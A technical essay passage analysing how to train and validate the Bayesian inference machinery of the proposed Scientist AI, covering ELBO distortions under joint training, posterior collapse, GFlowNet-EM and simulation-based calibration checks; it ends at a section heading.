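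Developers could estimate the reward from a random part of the data, but this would add noise to the residuals. If each estimate of ln R had an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected squared residual would rise by 0.25. A perfect sampler would then have an expected loss of 0.25 instead of 0, and the answer of 90% in the earlier example would have 0.61 instead of 0.36. Unless developers knew the size of the noise, they would lose the advantage of knowing the minimum loss, which made the GFlowNet objective attractive.

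Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing epistemic inconsistencies, which suggests comparing the system's answers with one another. For example, the answers should satisfy P(a) P(b | a) = P(b) P(a | b), which a developer can check without knowing the posterior. But a system can be consistent and still start from the wrong assumptions about its sources, so any concrete J would also have to tie the answers to the chosen prior and the data.

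J must also penalise errors on every allowed query, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of only ten tokens. Most are meaningless, but training could check only a tiny fraction of the meaningful ones, and answers to the rest would depend on how well the network generalises. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the system's answers converge to the posterior on the queries it will receive in use. The posterior is J's unique minimum, but training on J is not guaranteed to reach it.

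The design also restricts how J may learn from predictions about the future. Bengio and colleagues suggest one construction that adds two losses, one for past data and their explanations and the other for future consequences. Training on the second loss treats the explanatory beliefs as constants, so an error in a prediction about the future can't change the system's account of the past. They consider this sufficient to exclude an explicit reward for consequences, but have not yet analysed whether it satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

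A footnote in the same part of the paper cites the work of Deleu and colleagues on causal graphs as an early implementation. That work demonstrates approximate Bayesian inference over structured hypotheses, but its hypotheses are graphs over variables fixed in advance. The Scientist AI would have to judge open-ended sentences and find the explanations relevant to them.

The language-model work by Edward Hu and colleagues is closer in this respect, since it samples text, including chains of reasoning. Bengio and colleagues compare their Explainer to these chains, but want it to propose separate statements whose truth the Predictor then evaluates. They also say that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, although they think experiments that do could provide evidence about their approach. A pretrained model would supply a convenient reward, but that reward would measure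 how likely people are to write an explanation, which can differ from how likely the explanation is to be true. If the model that computes the reward keeps learning, as in GFlowNet-EM, the target changes during training, and even a loss of zero shows only that the sampler matches the model's latest version.

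## When training improves the score by changing the model

The ELBO measures progress towards the posterior only while the generative model stays fixed. For most subjects, nobody can write down in advance how causes produce effects or how often sources are wrong. Developers therefore usually train the generative model together with the approximate posterior, q, and use the same score for both. A higher score then no longer shows that q has come closer to the posterior that people wanted.

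Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the generative model. For one observation x, the score is

ELBO = ln p_θ(x) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(z | x)).

Adjusting θ to make the data more probable raises the first term, which is the reason for training the model. The second term, the gap between q and the posterior, shrinks when q moves towards the posterior, but also when θ changes the posterior into a shape that q can easily match.

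### A river with two hidden causes

Suppose the height of a river depends on rainfall and snowmelt, and nobody records either. Write x for the height relative to its average, z₁ for rainfall and z₂ for snowmelt:

x = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + noise.

The two causes are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance s². The strength of each cause relative to the noise is a = w₁²/s² for rainfall and b = w₂²/s² for snowmelt.

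Although rain and snowmelt are independent, they become linked once someone has measured the river. If the river is high and there was little rain, there was probably a lot of snowmelt. A q that treats the two as independent cannot represent this link.

The size of the gap follows from the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1 + a and 1 + b, and its determinant is 1 + a + b. The best independent q has the correct means, but its variances are 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + b). Putting these into the KL divergence between two normal distributions gives

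gap = ½ · ln[(1 + a)(1 + b) / (1 + a + b)],

which is the same at every river height.

With s² = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 2, both a and b are 4, and the gap is 0.51 nats per observation. If the model changes so that w₁ = √8 and w₂ = 0, then a is 8, b is 0, and the gap is zero. Both models give the river height a variance of 9, so they assign the same probability to any set of measurements. The score rises by 0.51 nats per observation only because snowmelt no longer affects the river in the model.

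Suppose the river is at x = 6, two standard deviations above average, and someone asks whether snowmelt was more than one standard deviation above its own average.

| Model and method | Probability that snowmelt was high | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes, exact posterior | 67% | 0 |
| Both causes, best independent q | 77% | 0.51 |
| Rainfall only, independent q | 16% | 0 |

The 16% is the prior probability. If both causes are real, training has moved the answer from 10 percentage points too high to 51 points too low. A developer who compares q with the new model's posterior will find that they match exactly.

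The change can happen gradually. If a + b stays at 8, the gap is 0.51 for an even split, 0.42 for 6 and 2, and 0.29 for 7 and 1, so training tends to amplify any small imbalance. If training can also adjust the noise level, a model with no causes and a noise variance of 9 gets the same top score.

More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, because the difference in ELBO grows with each measurement. Over 1,000 measurements it is 511 nats. Someone who mistook the ELBO for the log probability of the data would conclude that the measurements favour the rainfall-only model by about 10²²² to one, when they favour neither model. A prior favouring two causes would hardly help, because its effect stays the same however many measurements there are.

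### When the data do show the missing cause

Better measurements may not prevent this. Suppose hydrologists install a snow gauge whose reading is y = c·z₂ + noise, with a noise variance of 1. They know rain doesn't affect this gauge, so they build that into the model.

If c is 1, the river height and the gauge reading have a correlation of 0.47, which is easy to see on a graph. The true model has a gap of 0.38 nats. A rival model in which snowmelt moves the gauge but has no effect on the river predicts no correlation. This lowers its log-likelihood by 0.13 nats per pair of readings, but its gap is zero, so its ELBO is about a quarter of a nat higher than the true model's. The true model scores better than this rival only if c is greater than 2, which means the variance of the gauge's signal is more than four times that of its noise.

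In this case, developers could detect the mistake from the observable data, but not from the ELBO, even if they computed it on new data. They would have to estimate ln p(x) separately or check whether the model reproduces the correlation.

### Biased estimates in time series

Researchers found distortions of this kind well before current AI systems. Expectation maximisation (EM), a common way to train a model with hidden variables, alternates between an E-step, which improves q while the model stays fixed, and an M-step, which improves the model while q stays fixed. In variational EM, q comes from a limited family, and both steps raise the same ELBO.

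In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, Turner and Sahani (2011) derived systematic biases in the parameters that this method finds for simple time series. A simpler q sometimes led to less bias than a more complex one.

This is possible because the bias depends on how the gap changes with θ, not on its size. At the θ with the highest ELBO, any small change that would raise the log-likelihood of the data would widen the gap by the same amount. A gap of two nats under every model would not affect which model is chosen, but a gap of 0.1 nats under the true model and zero under a rival could, if the data barely distinguished the two.

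A richer q may still be necessary. Cheema's *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* considers models that infer both a hidden state and the unknown rule by which it changes. It proves that treating the two as independent can excessively bias the estimate of the process noise, the random part of the state's movement.

### Posterior collapse

In the river example, the system's answer about snowmelt ends up equal to the prior whatever the river does. Researchers usually call this posterior collapse, a familiar problem in variational autoencoders, especially when the network that generates the data is powerful enough to do so without using the hidden variables.

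Two papers disagree about what causes collapse. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi and colleagues, 2018) showed that models with the same ELBO can differ greatly in how much information their hidden variables carry about the data. A high ELBO therefore doesn't guarantee useful hidden variables, and neither does a high ln p(x). *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (Lucas and colleagues, 2019) studied linear models and found that collapse can come from ln p(x) itself, which may have local maxima where some hidden variables are unused. It also proved that, for these models, the ELBO adds no spurious local maxima beyond those of ln p(x).

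The river example gives some support to both. With only river heights to explain, ln p(x) is the same with or without snowmelt, but the ELBO is higher without it, so training favours removing it.

With the snow gauge, more of the problem comes from the ELBO. Lucas and colleagues' linear models let every hidden variable affect every observable, so training could redefine the hidden variables to close the gap without making the data less probable. For c = 1, one of them would become roughly 0.66 × rainfall + 0.75 × snowmelt. The hydrologists' rule that rain cannot affect the gauge excludes this solution, so training has to trade some fit to the data for a smaller gap. Building correct causal knowledge into a model can therefore create a trade-off that would not arise without it.

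Training on a tighter bound, such as the estimate of ln p(x) that averages over several draws from q, leaves a smaller gap that can be reduced by changing the model. However, *Tighter Variational Bounds Are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) found that this can make q harder to train. With K draws, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient grows like √K for the model but shrinks like 1/√K for the inference network. With enough draws, the score is close to ln p(x) for almost any q, so improving q barely changes the score. This makes a tighter bound a poor choice if users mainly want answers about the hidden variables.

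### GFlowNet-EM

In *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (2023), Hu, Malkin, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the limited q with a GFlowNet, which doesn't have to treat hidden variables as independent.

Their first experiment used points from four clusters arranged in a grid. Each cluster had four subclusters, called petals, at known distances from its centre. Each point's cluster and petal were hidden, and the model had to learn only the four centres. The same point could belong to the top-left petal of one cluster or the top-right petal of another, so its two hidden labels depended on each other. The table gives the average log probability per data point over 20 runs.

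| Centres used | Log probability per point |
|---|---|
| True centres | −5.62 |
| Learned with the exact posterior | −5.79 |
| Learned with GFlowNet-EM | −5.77 |
| Learned with independent labels | −7.26 |

With independent labels, training put the centres in the wrong places. Here the distortion does show up in predictions of the observable data, probably because the model can do little to compensate when the distances are known.

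In the second experiment, on grammar, the observed data were sentences of up to 20 tokens, and the hidden variable was each sentence's parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases. Hu and colleagues measured how well each grammar predicted new sentences and how closely its trees matched trees that people had labelled. In a context-free grammar, the rules for expanding a phrase don't depend on the surrounding phrases, so a computer can sum over all possible trees.

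| Grammar and training method | Log penalty per word (lower is better) | Agreement with human trees (F1 score, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free, exact sum over trees | 5.61 | 39.5 |
| Context-free, GFlowNet-EM | 5.70 | 34.9 |
| Context-free, GFlowNet-EM with a prior on tree shapes | 5.79 | 48.4 |
| Not context-free, GFlowNet-EM | at most 5.46 | 38.7 |

The grammar whose trees best matched the human-labelled ones made the worst predictions of the four. Its extra prior came from the shapes of human-labelled trees, which gave it information that the others lacked. Even so, a developer choosing among these grammars by their predictions would have rejected it.

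The GFlowNet's mistakes can also become part of the model. For example, the sampler described earlier never produces hypothesis C, although C has a posterior probability of 50%. If hypotheses A, B and C explain the data equally well, their posteriors equal their priors of 30%, 20% and 50%. The M-step fits the model to the sampler's draws, so it changes these priors to 60%, 40% and 0%. The sampler now matches the posterior exactly, and the probability of the data hasn't changed. Comparing the sampler with the target within small subsets of hypotheses would have revealed the missing C before the update, but not afterwards, because the target now excludes C too.

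Hu and colleagues recognise that a poor sampler can bias the M-step, and they use several safeguards. In the basic algorithm, the model changes only when a moving average of the GFlowNet's loss is below a threshold. This may not help with C, because the loss can be low even if the sampler never visits C. They also add a sleep phase, which trains the GFlowNet on cases simulated from the current model. Half of these cases would come from C, so the sampler would soon learn to sample C. But this works only before the M-step has reduced C's probability to zero, because after that the model never simulates C.

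On images of handwritten digits, with eight possible codes at each position, GFlowNet-EM had an average penalty of 70.7 nats, compared with 80.8 for a standard method. But it also took more computation to train, because each draw from the posterior needed several passes through the network and alternating the two steps took more training iterations.

### What the other remedies cost

Freezing the model removes the incentive to distort it, but also preserves any errors it contains, such as an overestimate of how reliable sources are. Developers could freeze only the parts they know well. For example, fixing w₂ at 2 in the river model would keep snowmelt in the model while training adjusted the rest.

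In the river example, a richer q would need one more number, the correlation between rainfall and snowmelt, to close the gap. But this would only make the ELBO equal for the two models. If training has already reduced w₂ to zero, the slope of ln p(x) with respect to w₂ is also zero, so switching to a richer q wouldn't bring snowmelt back into the model. The computation needed to represent every dependence also grows quickly with the number of hidden variables.

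Developers can also train q and the model on separate signals, for instance by training q on simulated cases and then updating the model with q's draws. This stops q from gaining by dropping a hypothesis, but a limited q can still distort the model. In the river example, a q that treats the causes as independent and is trained this way has the correct mean and variance for each cause but misses their correlation. Starting from the true model, the first M-step would keep snowmelt but make both causes look weaker than they are, reducing both weights from 2 to 1.38 and raising the noise variance from 1 to 3.46.

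Developers can compare restarts by training several times from different random starting points and checking whether the answers agree. If some runs keep only rainfall and others only snowmelt, the data don't settle the question. The grammar experiment shows why this check is useful. With the exact sum over trees, the penalty per word had a spread of only 0.01 over five runs, while agreement with human trees had a spread of 7 points. The experiment used no approximate posterior, so a perfect q would not have removed this variation.

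Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence. If every run starts with a slightly larger weight on rainfall, all of them will probably remove snowmelt. Each restart also takes as much computation as the original training, which would be a serious obstacle for a very large system.

### When the hidden variable is written reasoning

The same problem can arise when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a model writes a careful derivation half the time and a stock phrase the other half. It answers correctly 90% of the time after a derivation and 10% after the stock phrase, so its overall success rate is 50%.

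Training could raise this to 90% in two ways. The model could learn to write a derivation every time, or it could learn to answer correctly 90% of the time after either text. In the second case, the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, so the posterior over reasoning traces equals the prior, which is posterior collapse with text as the latent variable. If q matches the posterior, the ELBO for the correct answer is ln 0.9 in both cases.

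Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping the reasoning model fixed while q learns. In the final stage, however, the reasoning model learns from q's traces, so it can change. A developer could test how much its answers depend on the traces by replacing a trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Does a fixed target protect the Scientist AI?

Bengio and colleagues treat causal models as hypotheses with posterior probabilities of their own, so in principle learning how the world works is part of the inference and doesn't move the target. Suppose the two river models, with and without snowmelt, each have a prior of 50%, and that observing river heights never changes those probabilities, however many are observed. When the river is at x = 6, the posterior probability that snowmelt was high is the average of the two models' answers, 67% and 16%, or about 42%. An answer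 of 16% would be wrong relative to this target, and an objective that is zero only at the posterior would penalise it.

The error can still occur with a fixed target if the approximation is too limited. Suppose a variational system assigns a probability to each river model but treats the causes within a model as independent. After 1,000 measurements, the ELBO is highest when the system gives the two-cause model a probability of about one in 10²²², even though that model's true posterior probability is 50%. The ELBO is then only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below the log evidence. Unlike with joint training, the target still contains the two-cause model, so a better approximation could recover it.

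The protection also depends on how the system calculates the probability of the data. The network could not change a probability that came from running a causal model's program. But running every program would be far too expensive, and the design relies on the network's own estimates. The Predictor Q supplies both the probability of each hidden statement that the Explainer proposes and the probability of the answer given that statement. For a single hidden statement z, the average is

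Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z).

Let z be "the claim is true" and y be "the source asserts the claim". Suppose sources assert claims of this kind 60% of the time. Very different estimates fit that figure equally well.

| Probability that the claim is true | Assertion if true | Assertion if false | Overall probability of assertion | Claim is true, given the assertion |
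|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 89% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If training rewards only predicting the assertion, the network can settle on any of these rows. The last row is another case of posterior collapse. The rule that the system must consider a claim's truth as a possible cause of its assertion puts the truth in the calculation but doesn't ensure that it influences the result.

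Bengio and colleagues expect the data to give the truth influence, because one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. This is a good argument when several sources report on the same claim. In the original example with three sources, the shared truth makes their reports agree more often than they would by chance. A system that ignored the truth and treated the reports as unrelated would lose about 0.17 nats per claim on average. But when each claim has only one source, there is no agreement to explain, and the system would have to rely on what it has learned about sources elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues call it an assumption that factual explanations will dominate, and say developers should test it, for example by inspecting the statements the Explainer produces.

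They also argue that the training objective would penalise a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, because such a rationale would violate the consistency constraints among the system's probabilities. But every row in the table obeys the rules of probability, so consistency alone cannot rule any out.

Using separate losses for the past and the future, as they suggest, doesn't solve this problem either. The probability that a past claim was true and the probability that a source would assert it are both part of the account of the past, so training on the same loss can still change them together. Developers could hold one probability fixed while training the other, as EM does, but the example with hypothesis C shows that an error in one can still pass into the other when the two steps alternate.

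## Testing the inference on simulated truth and exact answers

After fixing a generative model and training a network on it, a developer still needs to check whether the network's answers match the model's exact posterior. Training losses give only partial evidence, since a sampler can miss half the posterior and still have a loss of zero. Researchers therefore also compare the answers with exact posteriors, where these can be computed, or with hidden values that the model generated. Neither comparison tests whether the model is accurate.

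### Exact answers and long runs

The easiest test is to shrink the problem until a computer can list every combination of hidden values. Twenty hidden yes/no statements have about a million combinations, which a computer can easily list. The example with three sources has only eight possible patterns of reports, and the exact answer is 98.5%, 80%, 20% or 1.5%, depending on how many sources assert the claim. Checking the network against these answers reveals any error in the eight cases, such as an answer of 90% when all three sources assert the claim.

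Success on a small problem may not carry over to a large one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that exact answers are available only for the simplest models, which typically differ in structure from the models people want to use. A network could handle three independent sources perfectly and fail with a hundred sources who read one another's reports.

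For medium-sized problems, the usual reference is a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability if it runs for enough steps. A developer can run it for days on a few questions and compare the results with the network's instant answers.

Nobody can be certain how many steps are enough. In the leaked document example, if "both employees leaked it" and "neither did" each have a posterior probability of one in a million, a chain that changes its verdict on one employee at a time takes about a million steps on average to switch suspects, because it has to pass through one of these two states. A run of 10,000 steps would almost certainly end with 100% for whichever suspect it started with. Starting one chain from each suspect would expose the problem, but the developer has to know which alternatives to start from. Standard diagnostics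 can also miss such failures. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a widely used convergence check failed to detect a biased result, even though the chains were very long.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, doesn't need the exact posterior. It relies on the same fact as training on simulated cases, that the hidden value behind simulated data is a draw from the exact posterior. The procedure has five steps:

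1. Draw a hidden value from the prior.
2. Draw data from the likelihood, given that value.
3. Give the system the data and draw several values, say nine, from its approximate posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine are smaller than the hidden value. If some are equal to it, choose its rank at random among the tied places.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank from 0 to 9 occurs.

If the approximate posterior is exact, the hidden value and the nine draws come from the same distribution. The hidden value is then equally likely to take any of the ten places, so each rank should occur in 10% of the runs. Talts and colleagues introduced this version of the procedure. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) added the rule for ties, which the check needs to work for yes/no variables.

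The shape of the plot also shows what is wrong. A hump in the middle means the system's posteriors are too wide on average, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are too high or too low.

Suppose a system answers 90% after three assertions and 10% after three denials, and is exact when the sources disagree. Counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, ranks 0 and 9 would each occur in 8.9% of the runs and the middle ranks in about 10.5%. The plot would have a slight hump, as one would expect from an underconfident system. Talts and colleagues suggest around 20 runs per bar, or 200 runs for ten bars, but each end bar would then contain about 18 runs instead of 20, which could easily be chance. It would take around 3,000 runs to be reasonably sure that the hump is real.

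For yes/no claims, it is more efficient to group cases by the system's answer. If the system is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 simulated claims to which it gave 90% should be false. Finding only one or two false claims would suggest that the system is underconfident.

A single simulated case can't replace a check across many, because even an exact 95% interval will miss the truth 5% of the time, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes. The paper also notes that repeating the inference for every simulated dataset takes substantial computation. A network that can analyze any dataset in one pass needs much less.

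### The system that always answers 50%

Because half of all simulated claims are true, a system that ignores the reports and always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated and has perfectly even ranks. The table compares this system with four others. The last column is the average log score over simulated claims, where lower is better.

| System | Calibrated? | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | Yes | 0.693 |
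| Uses only the first source (80% or 20%) | Yes | 0.500 |
| Uses only the majority (89.6% or 10.4%) | Yes | 0.334 |
| Answers 90% or 10% if the sources agree, otherwise exact | No | 0.313 |
| Exact posterior | Yes | 0.282 |

The only system that fails the calibration check is closer to the exact posterior than three of the systems that pass. The log score ranks all five systems correctly. It can be computed here because the simulator supplies the truth.

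However, the log score has no known target when the exact posterior cannot be computed. A developer who saw only the score of 0.334 would not know that 0.282 was possible. The calibration check has a known target even then, which is one reason to run both.

Modrák and colleagues showed that SBC can detect a system that simply returns the prior, if the ranked quantity depends on the data as well as on the hidden value. They recommend ranking by the likelihood of the data. Researchers had widely believed that SBC could never detect such a system. In the three-source example, the likelihood is higher for whichever answer the majority supports, so ranking by it amounts to checking whether an answer agrees with the majority. The simulated truth agrees with the majority 89.6% of the time, but draws from the system that always answers 50% agree only half the time. With nine draws per run, the truth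 would take the top rank in 18% of runs and the bottom rank in 2%.

They tested this on a model with two unknown averages and three observations. When the approximate posterior was equal to the prior, every check based on the averages alone passed, but checking the likelihood revealed the error after a handful of simulations. When the posterior ignored only one of the three observations, this took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one observation out of 20, checking the likelihood of all the data gave little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations, but checking the likelihood of just the ignored observation revealed it fairly quickly. That last check is more useful to a developer who already suspects a particular omission.

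The system that uses only the majority also passes the likelihood check, because its two errors cancel. It answers 89.6% after three assertions, when it should answer 98.5%, and 89.6% after two, when it should answer 80%. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any incorrect posterior, checking some quantity will reveal the error. The ratio of the exact posterior to the approximate one always works, but calculating it requires the exact posterior.

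A study of cell images shows that the difference between calibration and the log score matters outside toy examples. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Virtual Staining* (Tonks, Hood and colleagues, 2026) compared two image generators that predict how a cell would look after fluorescent staining. The dataset had 30,000 images, and the real stained image supplied one true value for each cell feature. The two generators did about equally well on a rank check, but their log scores differed clearly, by more than 10 nats per cell for one measure of brightness. Tonks and colleagues subtract from each generator's log score the score of a baseline that ignores the input image, much like the system that always answers 50%, and call the difference information gain. The better generator produced realistic images but beat the baseline in only five results, and the other never beat it.

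### Checks near the data at hand

SBC averages over all the datasets possible under the prior, but a user has one particular dataset. Säilynoja and colleagues proposed posterior SBC, which focuses on that dataset. The developer draws hidden values from the system's posterior for the real data, simulates additional data from each, and has the system infer a new posterior from the real and simulated data together. If the system is exact, the ranks of the hidden values among draws from the new posteriors should again be evenly distributed.

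In one case study, a model of 50 groups with five observations each, ordinary SBC missed a problem even after many runs because the problem was confined to a small region of the prior. Posterior SBC detected it. In another, ordinary SBC detected a problem that didn't affect inference on the observed data. Posterior SBC adds negligible computation for a trained network, so the researchers suggest using it by default.

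Posterior SBC starts from the system's own posterior, so it can miss an error already in that posterior. Suppose a system wrongly starts from a prior of 1% and therefore answers 39% after three assertions. If it then updates correctly, to 72% after a fourth assertion or 14% after a denial, posterior SBC will not detect the error. Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the code implements the model correctly, which rules out this error. A developer who can't assume that also needs ordinary SBC, which draws the hidden values from the intended prior.

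### Coverage and overconfidence

Coverage tests measure how often a stated range contains the simulated truth. In the river model with two hidden causes, the best approximation that treats rainfall and snowmelt as independent is overconfident. Its 95% intervals for rainfall contain the simulated rainfall only 76% of the time.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran such tests on seven inference algorithms and seven problems, including modelling a queue, an epidemic, and predators and prey, and estimating the masses of colliding black holes. They gave the algorithms between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from. They then used at least 5,000 new simulated cases to test networks that can handle any dataset without retraining, and 300 to test algorithms that must start again for each dataset. Every algorithm was overconfident on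 at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many didn't reliably prevent it.

These problems had at most three unknown quantities, far fewer than a system that reasons about the world would face. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behaviour with more unknowns, but this would be hard to test because the computation needed to find the smallest region containing 95% of the probability can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

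TARP (tests of accuracy with random points) avoids that search. It picks a reference point, then measures what share of the system's draws lie closer to that point than the simulated truth does. If the posterior is exact, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A posterior equal to the prior also passes this test if the reference points don't depend on the data, just as it passes an ordinary coverage test. Reference points that depend on the data, such as the answer most sources gave, can reveal the problem.

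Hermans and colleagues found that averaging five independently trained networks consistently increased coverage, though not always enough. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later remedies that reduced overconfidence in experiments. One adds a penalty during training that favours wider posteriors. The other uses Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights and can work with few simulations.

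Delaunoy prefers a posterior that is too wide to one that is too narrow, because a narrow one can make scientists reject a true theory, while a wide one only stops them from rejecting a false one. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to a guardrail against rare harms, where giving the evidence too little weight can be the dangerous error. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 0.1%, the evidence raises it to 5%, and the guardrail blocks any action above 1%. A system that stays too close to the prior might answer 0.5% and allow the action.

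### Telling real draws from approximate ones

A classifier two-sample test trains a second network to distinguish exact posterior draws from the system's draws. If the second network does no better than guessing, the test has found no difference. Where no exact posterior is available, the developer can instead train the network on simulated reports, half paired with the simulated truth and half with a draw from the system.

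In the three-source example, the best possible classifier would be right 70% of the time against the system that always answers 50%, and about 55% of the time against the system that uses only the majority. This test can therefore catch a system that passed both the calibration and the likelihood checks. But an accuracy of 50% may also mean that the classifier wasn't good enough to find the difference. When the classifier does find a difference, its accuracy doesn't show the direction of the error. Hermans and colleagues illustrate this with two approximations, one too narrow and one too wide, that a classifier separates equally well from the exact posterior.

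### Enclosing the error between two bounds

The ELBO lies below ln p(x) by the KL divergence from q to the posterior. On simulated data there is also an upper bound. Average the same quantity, ln p(x, z) − ln q(z), over values of z from the exact posterior instead of from q, and the result is

ln p(x) + KL(posterior ‖ q).

The hidden values used to generate the simulated datasets serve as these draws. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one cancels ln p(x) and leaves the sum of the two KL divergences. Modrák and colleagues trace the idea of estimating this sum from simulated datasets to Grosse and colleagues (2016) and Domke (2021).

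For an answer of 90% after three assertions, the lower bound is −1.453 and the upper bound is −1.287, so the width is 0.166 nats. Averaged over all simulated reports, the width is 0.086 for the system that answers 90% or 10% when the sources agree, 0.128 for the system that uses only the majority, and 1.25 for the system that always answers 50%. Only the exact posterior has a width of zero, so this measure has a known best value, which the log score lacks. A wrong system can pass a calibration check but can't reach zero width.

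The developer has to be able to calculate both p(x, z) and q(z), which is often impossible when the model is a complicated simulator. The guarantee for individual answers is also loose. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both divergences limits the average error to half the square root of the width, so guaranteeing an average error of at most one percentage point requires a width of at most 0.0004 nats.

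Any test on simulated cases can also miss q's errors about rare hypotheses. The upper bound penalizes q heavily for leaving out a hypothesis, but only if the simulator produces that hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million will turn up about once in a million simulations. Developers can make the simulator produce such cases more often and correct for the extra frequency, provided they have thought of the hypothesis.

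### Better predictions from a worse posterior

Researchers often judge inference by the average log probability that a system gives to observable data it hasn't seen. This is much simpler than testing against simulated truth or exact answers, but it can give a worse posterior a higher score. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) constructs cases where this happens.

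The first example used 100 simulated data points whose scatter grew along the line, and fitted a model that assumed constant scatter. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07 for the slope, so the relationship was clearly positive. Among approximations of different widths, the one with the best predictive score had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which leaves open whether there is any relationship.

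In the second case, they used a standard algorithm and varied its learning rate, as a practitioner might. The learning rate with the best predictive score gave the worst of the five approximations. With ten data points, some widened approximations predicted new data better than the exact posterior did, even when the model was correct.

The three-source example shows why a correct model doesn't prevent this. Suppose the claim is true, all three sources have asserted it, and many more sources now report, 80% of which assert it too. The exact posterior of 98.5% predicts that 79% will assert it, while an overconfident answer of 100% predicts 80% and scores slightly better. The exact posterior would score better over many claims, some of them false, but it may not with one dataset and one truth.

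A wrong model can produce a much larger difference. Suppose again that the model assumes sources are right 80% of the time when they are really right 60% of the time. After three assertions, three different answers each have something in their favour:

| Answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | The exact posterior under the assumed model |
| 77% | The correct probability, given how reliable the sources really are |
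| 59% | The answer that best predicts a fourth report under the assumed model |

The real chance that a fourth source asserts the claim is 55%. A system that believes sources are right 80% of the time can predict this only if it gives the claim a 59% chance of being true. Training on predictions would move its answer from too high to too low, because the answer has to compensate for the system's wrong belief about how reliable the sources are.

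Lai and colleagues accept and use this divergence from the posterior in predictive variational inference. If the model is correct and q is flexible enough, their method and ordinary Bayesian inference converge on the same parameter as data accumulate. A persistent difference therefore indicates that the model is wrong, and can suggest which part to change. In one application, to microscope images of molecules whose shape varied, the exact posterior concentrated on a single angle with unjustified confidence, while their method recovered the range of angles. They also provide a setting that moves gradually between the best predictions and the Bayesian posterior. Departing from the posterior is sensible for someone who wants forecasts, but it would count as an error for the Scientist AI, whose honesty is defined as closeness to the posterior.

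Deshpande and colleagues conclude that developers should decide what their goal is and choose a measure for it. If the goal is an accurate posterior, they recommend exact answers, long sampling runs and simulation-based calibration over predictive scores.

### When the simulator is wrong

Every test that uses simulated truth draws that truth from the model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification using transport-Lagrangian distances* (Scarinci, Fehler and Marzouk, 2021) describes rank plots as entirely "within-the-model" tools. The paper is about earthquakes, where the model is usually inaccurate because researchers know only roughly how fast waves travel through the rock.

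The earlier comparison can reverse if real sources are less reliable than simulated ones. A system that gives the exact posterior has an average log penalty of 0.28 on simulated claims and passes every check. If real sources are right only 60% of the time, its average penalty on real claims is 0.83, worse than the 0.69 for the system that always answers 50%.

The tests would also miss the damage if training removed snowmelt from the river model, because the simulator would then produce rivers that snowmelt doesn't affect.

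*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the same difficulty in physics, where a new observation can test a prediction but nobody can observe the true parameters. Making a simulation match the world requires real data, which are scarce for hidden facts.

### A simulator for sentences

Talts and colleagues write that SBC requires just one assumption, a generative model. This is a very large assumption for open-ended statements in natural language. In principle, the Scientist AI design has such a model, because its hypotheses are programs with a prior based on their length. A developer could draw a program from that prior, run it, and record both the facts and what people say about them. But a short program drawn at random would almost never produce anything like people reporting on a meeting.

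Alternatively, the system could run the simulation itself. It would draw the truth of a claim from its own prior, draw reports from its own probabilities for what sources say, and then judge the claim from those reports. This test needs only calls to the network and would reveal contradictions among the system's answers. However, a system would also pass if its probabilities were consistent but wrong, even if they implied that the truth of a claim has no influence on what anyone says.

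Developers could also write small artificial worlds in code. A program might determine who attended a meeting, what they agreed and who has a reason to lie, and a language model could then write each person's account. The same model can calculate how probable those accounts would be under each possible combination of hidden facts. Ten hidden yes/no facts have 1,024 combinations, so a computer could calculate the exact posterior from the full text, including clues in the wording. This would test inference from language against exact answers, but only in worlds simple enough to program.

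A language model could invent the scenarios as well, which would cover far more subjects, but the prior would then come from the kinds of stories people write. Suppose a lone witness lies in 30% of the generated scenarios, because stories need conflict, but in only 5% of real cases. A system that learned these scenarios perfectly would assign a real witness's claim a 70% probability of being true when the correct figure is 95%, and tests on newly generated scenarios would not reveal the error.

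## Checking that the hidden variable means what the question means

A network can match its model's exact posterior and still answer a different question from the one people asked. In a simulation, a programmer decides which variable stands for the truth of a claim. When a system learns from real reports, nobody observes that variable, and the one labeled "the claim is true" could stand for something else.

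### Swapping true and false

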